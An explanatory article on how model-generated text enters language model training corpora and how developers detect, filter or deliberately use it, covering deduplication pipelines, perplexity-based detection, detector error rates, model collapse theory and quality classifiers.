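# Detecting and filtering model-generated text in language model training data

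## What model-generated text is and how it enters training data

A language model is a program that assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one) given the preceding text. It writes by picking one token after another. It learns the probabilities from existing text, and until chatbots came into wide use at the end of 2022, people had written nearly all of that text. Models now draft web pages, reviews and answers to questions online, and some of this output ends up in the training data of later models.

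Model-generated text is text that a language model produced, whether or not a person asked for it or checked it. AI-edited text is text that a person drafted and a model then revised. Mixed text contains some passages written by people and others that are generated or AI-edited. Much of the disagreement about detection depends on these distinctions.

### How developers assemble training data

The first stage of training a language model, pretraining, uses a very large body of mostly web text called the pretraining corpus. Some companies crawl the web themselves, but many corpora start from Common Crawl, a public archive of website snapshots that has been running since 2007. Common Crawl reports that its October 2026 snapshot holds 2.16 billion pages.

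Raw web pages are poor training material. In *The FineWeb Datasets*, Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024) described how they turned 96 Common Crawl snapshots into a corpus of 15 trillion tokens, testing their choices by training small models on each version of the data. They first extracted text from the original HTML, because Common Crawl's ready-made plain text keeps so many menus and so much boilerplate that models trained on it did worse than models trained on the newly extracted text. They then applied a blocklist for adult sites, a language classifier that kept only pages with an English score of at least 0.65, and rules to remove repetitive or malformed pages.

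The last basic step was deduplication. MinHash converts each document's overlapping five-word sequences into short numerical fingerprints, so a computer can find pairs that share roughly three quarters of their content without comparing every page with every other. Penedo and colleagues were surprised to find that removing duplicates across all snapshots at once did harm, which they discovered only by training models on the results. It deleted up to 90% of the oldest snapshots, and in the old snapshot they examined, the text that remained was worse than the text that was removed. Deduplicating each snapshot separately worked better.

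The pipeline described in *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) discarded most of the documents it started with. It began with 252.6 billion documents from 104 crawls ending in December 2024. Rules of thumb about spam, length, language and repetition cut these to 38.8 billion. Removing exact copies left 12.8 billion, removing near-copies left 9.8 billion, and removing repeated passages left 9.7 billion. A classifier then scored each remaining document for quality, and the developers dropped low-scoring documents and repeated the best ones up to seven times.

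No step in that sequence tests whether a person wrote the page. The quality score may even favor model-generated text, because the classifier's examples of good text included OpenHermes-2.5, UltraChat and WildChat, which consist largely of chatbot answers. *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026) describes a similar sequence of extraction, filtering and deduplication for crawls up to October 2025.

Fine-tuning comes after pretraining, uses far less data, and is meant to shape how the model behaves. The data is mainly example answers for the model to imitate and pairs of answers with a judgement about which is better. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) reports that millions of human preference judgements are in use and that developers often treat them as a gold standard.

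### Four routes into the data

Developers deliberately add much of the model-generated text in training data. The Olmo 3 developers ran a "midtraining" stage on 100 billion tokens between pretraining and fine-tuning, and about 58% of those tokens came from sources they label synthetic. These sources include mathematics problems, Python code, question-and-answer pairs made from Reddit and Wikipedia, and worked reasoning from other models. Developers don't need a detector for this kind of data because they already have the label.

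Published web pages carry no label showing whether a model wrote them. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) estimates that about 24% of crawlable pages contained generated or AI-edited text by August 2026, a figure that combines the two. The crawl date helps only a little in identifying generated text, since a page captured in 2026 may have been written in 2012.

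Paid annotators are a less visible source of model-generated text. In June 2023, for *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk a dollar per summary to summarise medical abstracts. They trained a classifier on summaries that people had written for an earlier study and summaries that ChatGPT produced from the same instructions, then ran it on the 46 new ones. They estimated that workers had used a language model for 33–46% of them. Keystroke logs gave some support, since the classifier labelled as human all five summaries that workers had typed without pasting anything. The sample is too small, and the task too well suited to chatbots, to give a rate for annotation in general, and the models of 2023 are long out of date. But workers paid per task still have an incentive to use a model, because they can earn more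 that way.

The remaining route is copying answers from another company's model. Training a weaker model on a stronger one's outputs is called distillation, and Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) calls it a widely used and legitimate method when a company applies it to its own models. In the same post, Anthropic accuses three Chinese laboratories, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of collecting over 16 million exchanges with its model Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026) reports that in September Anthropic attributed to Alibaba a further 151 million exchanges made between May and July 2026. Alibaba did not immediately respond to a request for comment.

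Reuters reviewed more than 300 documents for *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, published in The Straits Times. The article cites a 2024 paper in which researchers selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model, translated them, and built 10,750 bilingual examples to fine-tune Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B. OpenAI's terms restrict using its output to develop competing models, with exceptions.

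Distillation is harder to prove without records. Moonshot has denied building its models this way, and IBTimes UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* notes that similar outputs do not by themselves establish copying. One reason is that a model can pick up a chatbot's phrasing without distillation, from ordinary web pages that the chatbot wrote.

The need for detection therefore depends on how the text enters the training data. A developer who commissions synthetic data or distils a rival's model knows that the text is model-generated, though in the case of distillation the rival wants to detect it. A developer who uses crawled pages or buys annotations doesn't know which text is model-generated and needs a way to detect it.

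### From human-written to fully generated

A document can mix human and model writing, because people often use chatbots to edit their own text. *EditLens* (Thai, Emi and colleagues, 2025) cites an OpenAI study of over a million ChatGPT conversations in which about two-thirds of writing requests asked the model to change the user's own text rather than compose something new.

Thai and colleagues distinguish two ways a person and a model can both contribute to a document. If the person writes one paragraph and the model writes the next, the document has a boundary, and every word has one author. If the model paraphrases a paragraph the person wrote, there is no such boundary. The ideas and their order come from the person and the wording comes from the model, so a label on each word would be arbitrary, even for someone who had watched the whole process.

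One response is to replace the label with a quantity. In *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not*, Shan, Lee and Hao (2026) use an edit ratio, which is the smallest number of word insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns the human draft into the edited version, divided by the length of the longer text. If a model replaces 60 words of a 200-word draft, the ratio is 0.3. Untouched human text scores 0, and they assign fully generated text a score of 1.

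A single number still can't distinguish some kinds of editing that most readers would consider different. *MixDetect* (2026) measures the amount of editing by multiplying its scope (how much of the text the model touched) by its intensity (how strongly the model changed what it touched). A light polish of every sentence (1.0 × 0.2) therefore scores the same as a total rewrite of one fifth of the document (0.2 × 1.0).

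Evidence is mixed on whether AI editing changes text in the same way as AI generation, only less. *Linear Probing Provides Robust and Efficient Detection of Machine-Generated Text* (2026) suggests that it does. A score computed from a language model's internal activations rose with the amount of AI editing, strongly for one version of the method and moderately for another, and the paper describes a continuous spectrum of "machineness". Shan and colleagues found a different pattern in word use. Across eight models and five kinds of writing, generated text had a more varied vocabulary than human text and higher entropy, meaning that it used words more evenly. Edited text showed only a small rise in variety, and its entropy fell.

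Both findings can be true, because a score learned from internal activations may put texts in the right order even though their visible traces differ in kind. But the second finding is a reason to doubt that a detector trained on fully generated text will find fainter versions of the same traces in edited text.

If a detector must give a yes-or-no answer, the result depends on whether edited text counts as AI or human. Thai and colleagues tested Pangram, a commercial detector, on a mix of human, edited and generated texts, resetting its cut-off for each task. It was right 80.7% of the time when edited text counted as AI and 92.3% when it counted as human.

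### Perplexity, thresholds and errors

Many detectors build on perplexity, a measure of how surprising a text is to a given language model. For a text of *N* tokens it is

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})\right)$$

where *p* is the probability the model gave to each token after seeing the ones before it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model reads "The rain stopped at noon" and gives the five words probabilities of 1/2, 1/8, 1/8, 1/4 and 1/2. Their product is 1/1,024, the fifth root of that is 1/4, and the perplexity is its inverse, 4. On average the model was as uncertain as if it had been choosing among four equally likely words. Change the last word to "Leeds", at a probability of 1/64, and the perplexity doubles to 8.

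Model-generated text tends to be predictable to language models, so a simple detector treats low perplexity as a sign that a model wrote the text. Corpus builders have also used low perplexity as a sign of quality. CC-100, an older web corpus that Penedo and colleagues describe, kept only text with low perplexity under a small model trained on Wikipedia. A careless filter that removes low-perplexity text could therefore delete clean human prose too.

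Any detector outputs a score, and someone has to choose the threshold above which a text counts as model-generated. Veselovsky and colleagues flagged 21 of their 46 summaries when they required a predicted probability of 50%, and 15 when they required 98%, which gives their range of 33–46%.

At a fixed threshold, four counts describe how the detector performs. The table shows an invented corpus of 1,000 documents, 200 of which were written by a model.

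| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model-generated | 180 | 20 | 200 |
| Human-written | 40 | 760 | 800 |
| Total | 220 | 780 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of model-generated documents that the detector flags, here 180 of 200, or 90%. The false-positive rate is the share of human-written documents that it flags, here 40 of 800, or 5%. Precision is the share of flagged documents that are model-generated, here 180 of 220, or about 82%.

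Precision, unlike the other two, depends on prevalence, the true share of model-generated documents in the corpus. If a model wrote only 20 of the 1,000 documents, the same detector would flag 18 of those and 49 of the 980 human documents, and precision would drop to 27%. A developer who filters old web pages with a tool that did well on a balanced test set would mostly be deleting people's writing.

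Researchers often summarise a detector's performance across all thresholds by the area under its receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which plots sensitivity against the false-positive rate as the threshold moves. The area equals the chance that a randomly chosen generated text scores higher than a randomly chosen human one, so guessing gives 50% and perfect separation gives 100%. It is useful for comparing methods but overstates how well they work in practice, because it includes thresholds at which no one would run a filter. In *Beyond Fixed-Context Likelihood* (2026), a detector separated generated texts from untouched human drafts with an area of 93.5%, but its sensitivity at a 5% false-positive rate was 79%. When an AI had heavily edited the same drafts and the test still counted them as human, the area fell to 77.7% and the sensitivity to 52%.

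### Two disputes

Researchers disagree about whether text should be removed just because a model generated it. Some want it removed because they fear model collapse, the loss of rare content and quality when models train repeatedly on earlier models' output. Others would judge a document only by its quality, and they can point to developers who deliberately add billions of tokens of generated text to their training data.

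The other disagreement is about whether anyone can determine a text's origin. Optimists about detection think the wording contains enough evidence. Doubters expect editing and better models to remove that evidence, and would rather have companies mark text when they generate it, or rely on records of where a document came from.

A position on one dispute does not settle the other, but a decision about filtering involves both. Deleting every document flagged in the table above would remove 40 human-written documents along with 180 generated ones. Whether that loss is acceptable depends on how the generated documents would have affected a model trained on them, and the most direct way to find out is to train the model with and without them.

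## The case for removing text because a model wrote it

In a 2023 post on the blog Light Blue Touchpaper about a paper he had co-written, the computer scientist Ross Anderson compared the spread of model-generated text to plastic in the oceans and carbon dioxide in the atmosphere, and warned that "we're about to fill the Internet with blah". He also likened language models to fire, a good tool that pollutes, and left open how people should cope with the pollution. The case for removal starts from the same worry. If the harm comes from accumulation, developers should remove even the generated pages that read well, because inspecting pages one at a time would never reveal the damage.

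Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) distinguish two stages of model collapse in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, published in *Nature*. In early collapse, a model loses information about the tails of the distribution, meaning rare words, facts and styles. In late collapse, its output bears little resemblance to the original data and usually varies far less.

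### How the losses compound

Even an ideal model that exactly reproduces the word frequencies in its training data can lose rare words. If a word makes up one in a million of the tokens people write, and the model trains on a million tokens, the word occurs once on average, but there is a 37% chance that it doesn't occur at all. In that case the model gives it a probability of zero and never writes it, and no later model that learns only from this output can recover it.

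Common words can disappear too, but they are much less likely to. Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally proved in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (2024) that a word with λ occurrences in the original data survives *k* rounds with a probability of at least 1 − exp(−λ/*k*). Over ten rounds, the chance of survival is at least 9.5% for a word that occurred once, 63% for one that occurred ten times, and 99.99% for one that occurred a hundred times. Shumailov and colleagues add that low-probability material often concerns marginalised groups, so losing it is also a fairness problem.

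Real models also add things that were not in the original data. Shumailov and colleagues give the example of fitting a single bell curve to data with two peaks. However much data there is, the curve will put a lot of probability in the gap between the peaks, where there may be hardly any real observations. Samples from the gap then enter the next training set, where they look like any other data. Imperfect training procedures cause further errors of this kind. Each new model therefore reproduces errors from the previous one, both omissions and additions, and introduces more.

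A normal distribution shows how fast variety can shrink. Draw *n* samples from one with variance σ², fit a new normal distribution to them by maximum likelihood (choosing the mean and variance that make the samples most probable), draw *n* samples from the fit, and repeat. The maximum-likelihood variance is the average squared distance of the samples from their own mean. Their own mean always lies closer to them, by this measure, than the true mean does, so the estimate comes out too low, on average by a factor of 1 − 1/*n*. Each round starts from the previous fit, so the factors multiply:

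$$\mathbb{E}[\hat\sigma_k^2] = \left(1-\frac{1}{n}\right)^k \sigma^2$$

With *n* = 100, about 37% of the variance is left after 100 rounds. The frequency of rare events falls much more than the variance. A value at least three original standard deviations from the mean turns up about once in 370 draws from the original distribution, but about once in 1.4 million draws from a distribution with the same mean and 37% of the variance.

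Dividing by *n* − 1 instead of *n* removes the bias, so the expected variance stays at σ². But Suresh and colleagues proved that the variance in a chain of models still goes to zero with probability 1. This happens because the random changes multiply, so a variance that rises by 10% and then falls by 10% ends at 99% of where it began. Xu, He and Cheng (2025), in *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse*, studied a version in which the mean is known. They found that almost every run loses its diversity, but in a few the variance grows so large that the average squared error goes to infinity.

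### The *Nature* experiment

Shumailov and colleagues tested the idea on OPT-125m, a model from Meta with 125 million parameters. They fine-tuned it on WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles, which lowered its perplexity on such text from 115 to 34. Then they cut the articles into blocks of 64 tokens and had the model continue each block for another 64 tokens. This produced an artificial dataset as large as the original. They trained the next model on it and repeated the process for several generations. They ran the whole experiment five times.

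Later models trained on none of the original text still learned part of the task but did worse, with a loss the paper gives as "from 20 to 28 perplexity points". Mixing a random 10% of the original data into every round kept the degradation minor. The generated text changed in both ways the theory predicts. More of it was highly predictable to the first model, but it also had a growing tail of sequences that the first model would never have produced. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the first model continued with architecture, while the ninth-generation model listed jackrabbits with tails of different colours. Penalising repetition made performance worse, doubling the perplexity.

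The model was small even for 2024, and the researchers fine-tuned it instead of pretraining one from scratch, which they ruled out because of the energy it would use. They generated text with beam search, which looks for the most probable continuation and so discards rare wording by design. Developers seldom use beam search for open-ended writing.

Drayson, Yilmaz and Lampos (2025), in *Machine-generated text detection prevents language model collapse*, ran a similar loop with several ways of choosing the next token. After nine generations of beam search, the perplexity of SmolLM2, a small model, had risen from 13 to 89. With unrestricted random sampling, it rose only to 15. With a mild preference for likelier tokens (a "temperature" of 0.9), it rose to 24, and the score for diversity of wording fell from 83 to 24. The jackrabbits are therefore probably an artefact of beam search, but variety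 also falls under more ordinary settings.

### One round may be enough

A developer might reply that no one trains a hundred models in a chain. Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Strong Model Collapse*, argue that a single round can do harm. They analysed linear regression, in which a model learns to predict a number from *d* input features, and trained it on *n* examples of which a fixed share *p* is synthetic. When *n* is much larger than *d*, and in the simplest version of the problem, the error on real data is approximately

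$$\text{error} \approx \frac{\sigma^2 d}{n} + p^2c^2$$

Here σ² is the noise in the examples and *c*² measures how much the rule behind the synthetic examples differs from the true one. The first term shrinks as the dataset grows. The second doesn't contain *n*, so it sets a floor that more data cannot lower.

If *d* = 100 and σ² and *c*² both equal 1, a dataset that is 10% synthetic has a floor of 0.01, and the two terms are equal at 10,000 examples. With 1% synthetic data, the floor is 0.0001 and the terms are equal at a million examples. Past that point, even unlimited data of the same mixture could at most halve the error. The claim that as little as 1% synthetic data can stop larger datasets from helping is based on this result, which *Context Collapse* (2026) cites with a figure of 0.1%. Any fixed share gives a floor, so neither number is a threshold. However, the floor falls with the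 square of the share and may be too low to matter at the dataset sizes anyone uses.

Giving the synthetic examples less weight doesn't remove the problem. In theoretical work that directly supports filtering, Dohmatob and colleagues found that the best weight approaches zero when data is plentiful, which amounts to throwing the synthetic examples away.

The theorem assumes that the synthetic share stays constant as the dataset grows and that the synthetic examples are wrong in a consistent direction, because if *c*² is zero there is no floor. Dohmatob and colleagues also count as synthetic any data whose distribution differs from the real one, so a large forum of people who share a mistake would have the same effect. The theorem therefore supports removing systematically wrong data, and it applies to model-generated text only to the extent that such text is wrong in ways that the rest of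 the corpus is not.

Their experiments support the theory only partly for text. In small networks trained on images of handwritten digits, progress slowed and then flattened, as the theory predicts. In GPT-2 models trained on children's stories, synthetic data slowed the improvement from additional training, but they did not see a plateau, which they expected to appear with more training. The "real" stories in this test were also written by a language model, Mixtral.

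Two later results narrow the claim. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) found that one round of pretraining on a mixture of natural text and model-rephrased text did no harm at foreseeable scales, although textbook-style text that a model had composed often did. *Learning with Synthetic Data via SGD in High-Dimensional Linear Regression* (2026) proved that the floor also appears under stochastic gradient descent, the family of methods that developers use to train neural networks. It also proved that a simple two-stage protocol avoids the floor. Separating the data into stages presumably requires knowing which examples are synthetic, so this result supports detecting synthetic text more than deleting it.

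### Arguments that do not need collapse

Even without model collapse, generated text could make claims in a corpus look better supported than they are. Suppose three people independently look up a date for their web pages, and each gets it wrong one time in ten. All three will be wrong about one time in a thousand, so their agreement is good evidence. If one model with the same error rate writes all three pages and gives the same answer each time, all three will be wrong one time in ten. Training on the corpus treats the pages as three separate sources in both cases. Deduplication won't help if the mistake is worded differently on each page. People also copy each other's errors, but a popular chatbot can repeat an error across far more pages.

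Such errors may also be hard to notice. *SynthSentry* (Myakala, Namburi and colleagues, 2026) warns that "surface fluency is the last thing to go", so a model can sound competent while getting more facts wrong. This is plausible, but the paper offers little evidence for it, since its small fine-tuning test found no loss of accuracy from contaminated data.

A chatbot used by millions expresses a narrower range of views and phrasing than many people writing about the same subject would, and a later model trained on its text may learn that range as common usage. It is harder to predict whether social attitudes spread in this way. *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon* (2026) describes an experiment that uses generated biographies to test whether repeated training amplifies or mitigates a model's existing biases. Some traits may also pass between models through data that shows no visible sign of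 them.

The clearest loss so far is to people who study language. The program wordfreq tracked word use in more than 40 languages, drawing on books, subtitles, news, Wikipedia and social media. Its creator, Robyn Speer, stopped updating it because of generated text online, 404 Media reported. In *Why wordfreq will not be updated*, Speer wrote: "I don't think anyone has reliable information about post-2021 language usage by humans." ChatGPT used "delve" so much, for example, that the word's overall frequency went up. A count of how people write has to exclude generated pages, even if they are accurate and well written. But reliable labels would work as well as deletion for linguists, and a filter with many false positives would damage the record by removing unusual human writing.

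Scarce human-written text also has commercial value. Shumailov and colleagues describe a "first mover advantage" for developers who collected web text before chatbot output filled the web, and Anderson expected the benefit to go to firms that had already scraped the web or that control places where people talk. Newcomers can still use Common Crawl's older snapshots, which are public. But those snapshots contain nothing about later events, so developers will always need a source of new human writing.

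### The disputed premises

The most contested premise is that developers discard old human data. The mathematics of the *Nature* paper assumes that each model learns only from the output of the one before it, though the published article misstated this assumption until Shumailov and colleagues' *Author Correction* (2025). Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, object that after a developer trains a model "the entire internet is not deleted". Old pages remain available, and people add new ones. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) showed for linear regression that keeping all earlier data puts a limit on the error.

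Schaeffer and colleagues also dispute what "collapse" means. They counted eight definitions in 28 papers, from any increase in error to a total loss of variety. They read an earlier version of the OPT-125m experiment as showing that perplexity rose, fell back and levelled off at 12.5–50% above the first model's, which would count as collapse under some of these definitions but not others.

Another difficulty is that variance shrinks slowly when samples are large. The worked example used 100 samples a round. With a billion, 100 rounds would remove only about one ten-millionth of the expected variance. Xu and colleagues showed that if the sample doubles every round, the expected squared error in an estimated mean never exceeds twice its value after the first round. But by the survival formula above, a fact's chance of surviving depends on how many times it occurs, and even a corpus of a trillion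 tokens can contain a fact that appears on only one page. Schaeffer and colleagues, who reject the predictions of catastrophe, still expect models to lose some rare material, though they say it is unclear how much or how quickly.

Most of the theory also concerns a single line of models. *Epidemiology of Model Collapse* (2026) objects that thousands of models learn from and write into the same corpora, so errors spread from one line to another. That could make contamination harder to contain. However, *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) proved, for a broad range of networks of models, that a model trained entirely on another's output need not collapse if the other model learned only from stable sources. The risk in a generated page would then depend on what the model that wrote it had learned from, which a filter for model-generated text doesn't measure.

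## The case for judging text by quality, whoever wrote it

Developers filter a corpus to get a better model, so the natural test of a page is whether training on it helps. Authorship is at best a rough guide to that. A filter aimed at model-generated text keeps the spam, boilerplate and mistakes that people write, but removes a clear, accurate explanation if a chatbot drafted it. Proponents of judging text by quality also argue that generated text need not be harmful, even in large amounts. Their main theoretical evidence comes from changing one assumption in the collapse experiments.

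### Keeping the old data

*Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, by Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues, examines what happens when each model's output is added to the existing training data instead of replacing it. In their linear regression setup, people supply *n* examples with *d* input features and noise of variance σ². A model fits these examples and generates *n* more with fresh noise, and the cycle repeats on the combined data.

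Fitting a model to a batch recovers the rule behind that batch, plus a random error. If the developer discards the earlier batches, each model learns its predecessor's rule and adds a full new error. After *k* rounds, *k* independent errors have accumulated, so the expected squared error is *k* times the first model's.

If the developer keeps everything, the model after round *k* is the average of the fits to *k* equal batches. The older batches together give the previous model, and the new batch gives the previous model plus a new error. Averaging therefore shrinks the new error to 1/*k* of its size. Because the errors are squared before they are added, the error from round *i* counts for only 1/*i*²:

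$$\text{error}_k = \frac{\sigma^2 d}{n-d-1}\left(1+\frac{1}{4}+\frac{1}{9}+\dots+\frac{1}{k^2}\right) < \frac{\sigma^2 d}{n-d-1}\cdot\frac{\pi^2}{6}$$

The sum stays below π²/6, or about 1.645. After 100 rounds, the error is 100 times the first model's if the developer replaces the data each round, but 1.63 times if the developer keeps it, even though only 1% of the kept examples come from people. The dataset's growth does not fully explain the difference. If the developer discards the old data but generates a batch *k* times as large in round *k*, the terms become 1/*i* instead of 1/*i*². Their sum passes 5 by round 100 and grows without limit.

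Gerstgrasser and colleagues then pretrained small language models, of 9 to 125 million parameters, on short children's stories. When each generation's stories replaced the last, the error on held-out stories rose. When they accumulated, it stayed level or fell. (GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written the original stories, so no human text was involved at any point.)

This counters the prediction of runaway failure, but it is a weaker argument against filtering than it looks. The first model in the regression, trained only on human examples, has a lower error than every later model. A perfect filter would restore that error, which is up to 39% lower than the error of the last model in the accumulating chain. The generated examples in this setup contain nothing that the human ones lacked, so they could only do harm, and the theorem limits how much. Evidence that generated text can help has to come from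 cases where somebody selects or reworks it.

### What counts as collapse

Whether the accumulating chain collapses depends on how collapse is defined. If any increase in error counts, it has collapsed, because its error is 25% higher in the second round than in the first. Gerstgrasser and colleagues count only error that grows without limit, and by that definition the chain never collapses.

Schaeffer and colleagues describe a dispute of this kind. One group found that the error of an image generator doubled by the fifth round and then levelled off, and called this collapse. Gerstgrasser and colleagues took the same curve as evidence that keeping old data avoids collapse. Schaeffer is also an author of the Gerstgrasser paper, so this account comes from one side of the dispute. Other definitions of collapse concern different faults. In a chain of fitted bell curves, the average error grows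 without limit because the estimated mean drifts away from the true one, and this can happen whether or not rare values are disappearing.

Xu and colleagues accept that the field has no agreed definition, but they object to judging by averages because a developer trains one chain of models, not thousands, and wants to know what will probably happen to that one. *Context Collapse* makes a similar argument.

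The dispute matters less for choosing a filter than for predicting a catastrophe. A developer has reason to care about any avoidable loss, even one that levels off, and average error can hide the loss of rare material. When Gerstgrasser and colleagues repeated their test with generated pictures of faces, accumulating the data preserved large differences such as gender, but glasses and accessories seemed to disappear.

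### Did the newer crawls get worse?

If generated web text did serious harm, models trained on recent crawls should do worse than models trained on old ones. Hugging Face, whose researchers built the FineWeb corpus, made this comparison possible in 2024. It trained two 1.8-billion-parameter models on each of 96 Common Crawl snapshots, using a different random sample of 27 billion tokens for each model. It averaged each snapshot's benchmark scores over the last three checkpoints of both runs.

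Some crawls produced much better models than others, and the last few were among the strong ones. To see whether generated text might be involved, the researchers counted seven words and phrases that ChatGPT often used, among them "delve", "rich tapestry" and "as a large language model". The count stayed roughly flat until the crawl of early 2023, a few months after ChatGPT's release, and then climbed steeply. They concluded that the extra generated text did not seem to do drastic harm and might even help, though this might not hold for much larger training runs.

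That reading is fair, but it rests only on a correlation. Crawls differ in which sites they reach, what those sites discuss and how recent the pages are. Hugging Face checked the most common web addresses and possible leaks of benchmark questions, but found no conclusive explanation for the large differences between crawls. If unknown factors can move the scores that much, they could also hide a moderate drop caused by generated text. The phrase count shows that there was more generated text, but doesn't estimate how much.

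Generated text was also much less common when FineWeb appeared in spring 2024. Working back from the growth rates that Visokay and colleagues report, roughly 7% of crawlable pages contained generated or AI-edited text then, compared with about 24% in August 2026. Even if the smaller share was harmless, the larger one might not be. Separating the effect of the text from that of the crawl requires an experiment that holds the crawl fixed and changes only the generated part.

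### Synthetic text on purpose

Researchers who generate the text themselves can control its share of the training data exactly. In *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, Feiyang Kang and colleagues trained more than 1,000 models of up to 3 billion parameters on natural text, generated text and mixtures of the two. The natural text was unfiltered Common Crawl. Mistral, a 7-billion-parameter model, produced the generated text by rewriting crawled pages as clear, Wikipedia-like English, rewriting them as questions and answers, or composing textbook chapters from keywords and outlines.

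Training on rewritten pages alone was no faster than training on the crawl. But when the data budget was large, a mixture of one third rewritten and two thirds crawled text reached the same error five to ten times sooner than the crawl alone. In a finer search, the best share of Wikipedia-like text was about 30% at every scale tested. The best share of textbook chapters was often below 5% in small runs, though it rose with scale. A stronger generator didn't guarantee better training text. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model was a better rewriter than a 3-billion one, but a 70-billion one was no better than the 8-billion one overall and was worse at the Wikipedia style.

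Kang and colleagues also estimated the error that would remain with an unlimited model and unlimited data. It was lower for every mixture than for the crawl alone, whereas the theory of a synthetic-data floor would suggest the opposite. These estimates are extrapolated from modest models, and all the results concern a single round of training. The baseline was also weak, because the crawl was unfiltered and rewriting a page as clear English partly cleans it. The results therefore show that reworked text can improve on raw web text, but leave open whether it can improve on good human text.

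Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026) used a harder comparison in *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* They trained 1.2-billion-parameter models on 21 billion tokens and compared them with a model trained on DCLM, a heavily filtered web corpus. DCLM scored best among the existing datasets they tried, averaging 13.77 on twelve benchmarks. Rewriting pages in the style of Wikipedia scored lower, at 13.14. Turning pages into other formats did better, especially when web text made up the other half of the training data.

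| Format of the rewritten pages | Average, rewritten text only | Average, half web text | HellaSwag, rewritten text only | HellaSwag, half web text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths problems | 15.20 | 15.31 | 6.99 | 7.68 |
| Tables | 13.74 | 14.83 | 6.05 | 7.38 |
| Questions and answers | 13.12 | 14.45 | 6.63 | 7.70 |
| Tutorials | 12.32 | 14.30 | 6.39 | 7.71 |

On HellaSwag, where a model picks the most plausible continuation of a short passage, DCLM scored 9.25, well ahead of all the mixtures. Niklaus and colleagues attribute the gap to generated text, which lacks the variety of ordinary prose. The comparison is a little unfair, because the web half of the mixtures came from FineWeb pages with high educational scores, and those pages alone scored only 7.51. Still, the rewritten text scored even lower than that when used without any web text.

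More than half of the maths format's lead over DCLM in average score comes from one reading test, SQuAD, and Niklaus and colleagues themselves warn that text laid out like a test can raise scores without being better in general.

The strongest evidence for judging text by quality comes from rewriting poor pages. Niklaus and colleagues had a model rewrite the FineWeb pages with the lowest educational scores as tutorials, then replaced half of the high-scoring human pages with these rewrites. The average benchmark score rose from 11.82 to 12.99. A filter that removed all model-generated text would have removed the rewrites that produced this gain. In a later sweep, shares of generated text from 10% to 90% all beat the baseline, and scores peaked between 60% and 80%. Kang and colleagues found a much lower best share of 30%, probably partly because they measured how well models predict ordinary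 text rather than benchmark scores.

Whether generated text helped depended on how it was made. Two existing synthetic datasets, Cosmopedia and SYNTH, scored 10.33 and 10.03 on their own, below the high-scoring FineWeb pages, and Cosmopedia's text was composed from scratch. Uniformity was another weakness. When asked for maths problems, the small model Qwen 3 began 7,619 of 10,000 outputs with the same word, while SmolLM2, another small model, produced 1,897 different openings. In a smaller sample, SmolLM2 completed only 68% of its solutions, while Qwen 3 completed all of them. Models trained on SmolLM2's output still performed better, although someone inspecting single documents would probably have preferred Qwen 3's.

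### What a quality classifier rewards

Judging billions of pages by quality requires an automatic judge. In the usual method, which Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2025), in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, analyse in detail, a developer picks a small reference set of good documents and trains a classifier to tell them from ordinary web pages. The classifier then scores every page in the corpus, and the developer keeps the top few per cent. An ideal classifier of this kind gives a document *x* the score

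$$s(x) = \frac{p_{\text{ref}}(x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(x)+p_{\text{web}}(x)}$$

where the two probabilities say how likely such a document is in the reference set and on the web. A page three times as likely in the reference set scores 0.75. The score therefore rewards text for being unlike the web as well as for being like the reference set. Nait Saada and colleagues found that training on the selected pages improved benchmark results, but often made a model worse at predicting the reference documents themselves. They concluded that the score has more to do with style and subject than with how clean a text is.

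How the classifier treats generated text then depends on its reference set. *Towards Scalable Data Diversification for Language Model Pretraining via Leverage Score Sampling* (2026) reports that the DCLM classifier's examples of good text included OpenHermes 2.5 and popular Reddit explanations. The Olmo 3 classifier also used OpenHermes 2.5. This training gives pages in a chatbot's voice an advantage. By the formula, that advantage should shrink if developers retrain the classifier on newer crawls, where that voice is common.

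The other popular method uses a language model to judge quality. Hugging Face had Llama 3 rate about half a million FineWeb pages for educational value on a scale from 0 to 5, trained a small classifier to imitate the ratings, and kept only pages scoring 3 or more, which removed 92% of the corpus. *IMU-1* (2026) describes a small model whose developers ran this classifier over both web pages and synthetic textbooks. They nearly applied the same standard to text whoever wrote it, but in the first stage of training, web pages had to score above 2.75 and the textbooks only above 2.

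Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026), in *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, tested how much writing style affects the scores such classifiers give. They had a Qwen model rewrite 100,000 FineWeb pages in the style of Wikipedia, with instructions to change only the presentation. The mean score under the Hugging Face classifier rose from 1.19 to 1.49, and two Nvidia classifiers showed larger rises. Depending on the classifier, between 5% and just over 7% of the pages went from a score of 2 or below to a passing score. Students who rated 100 of the documents by the same criteria gave scores 0.77 points lower on average than a Llama model did, although the researchers had chosen documents whose scores changed most after rewriting.

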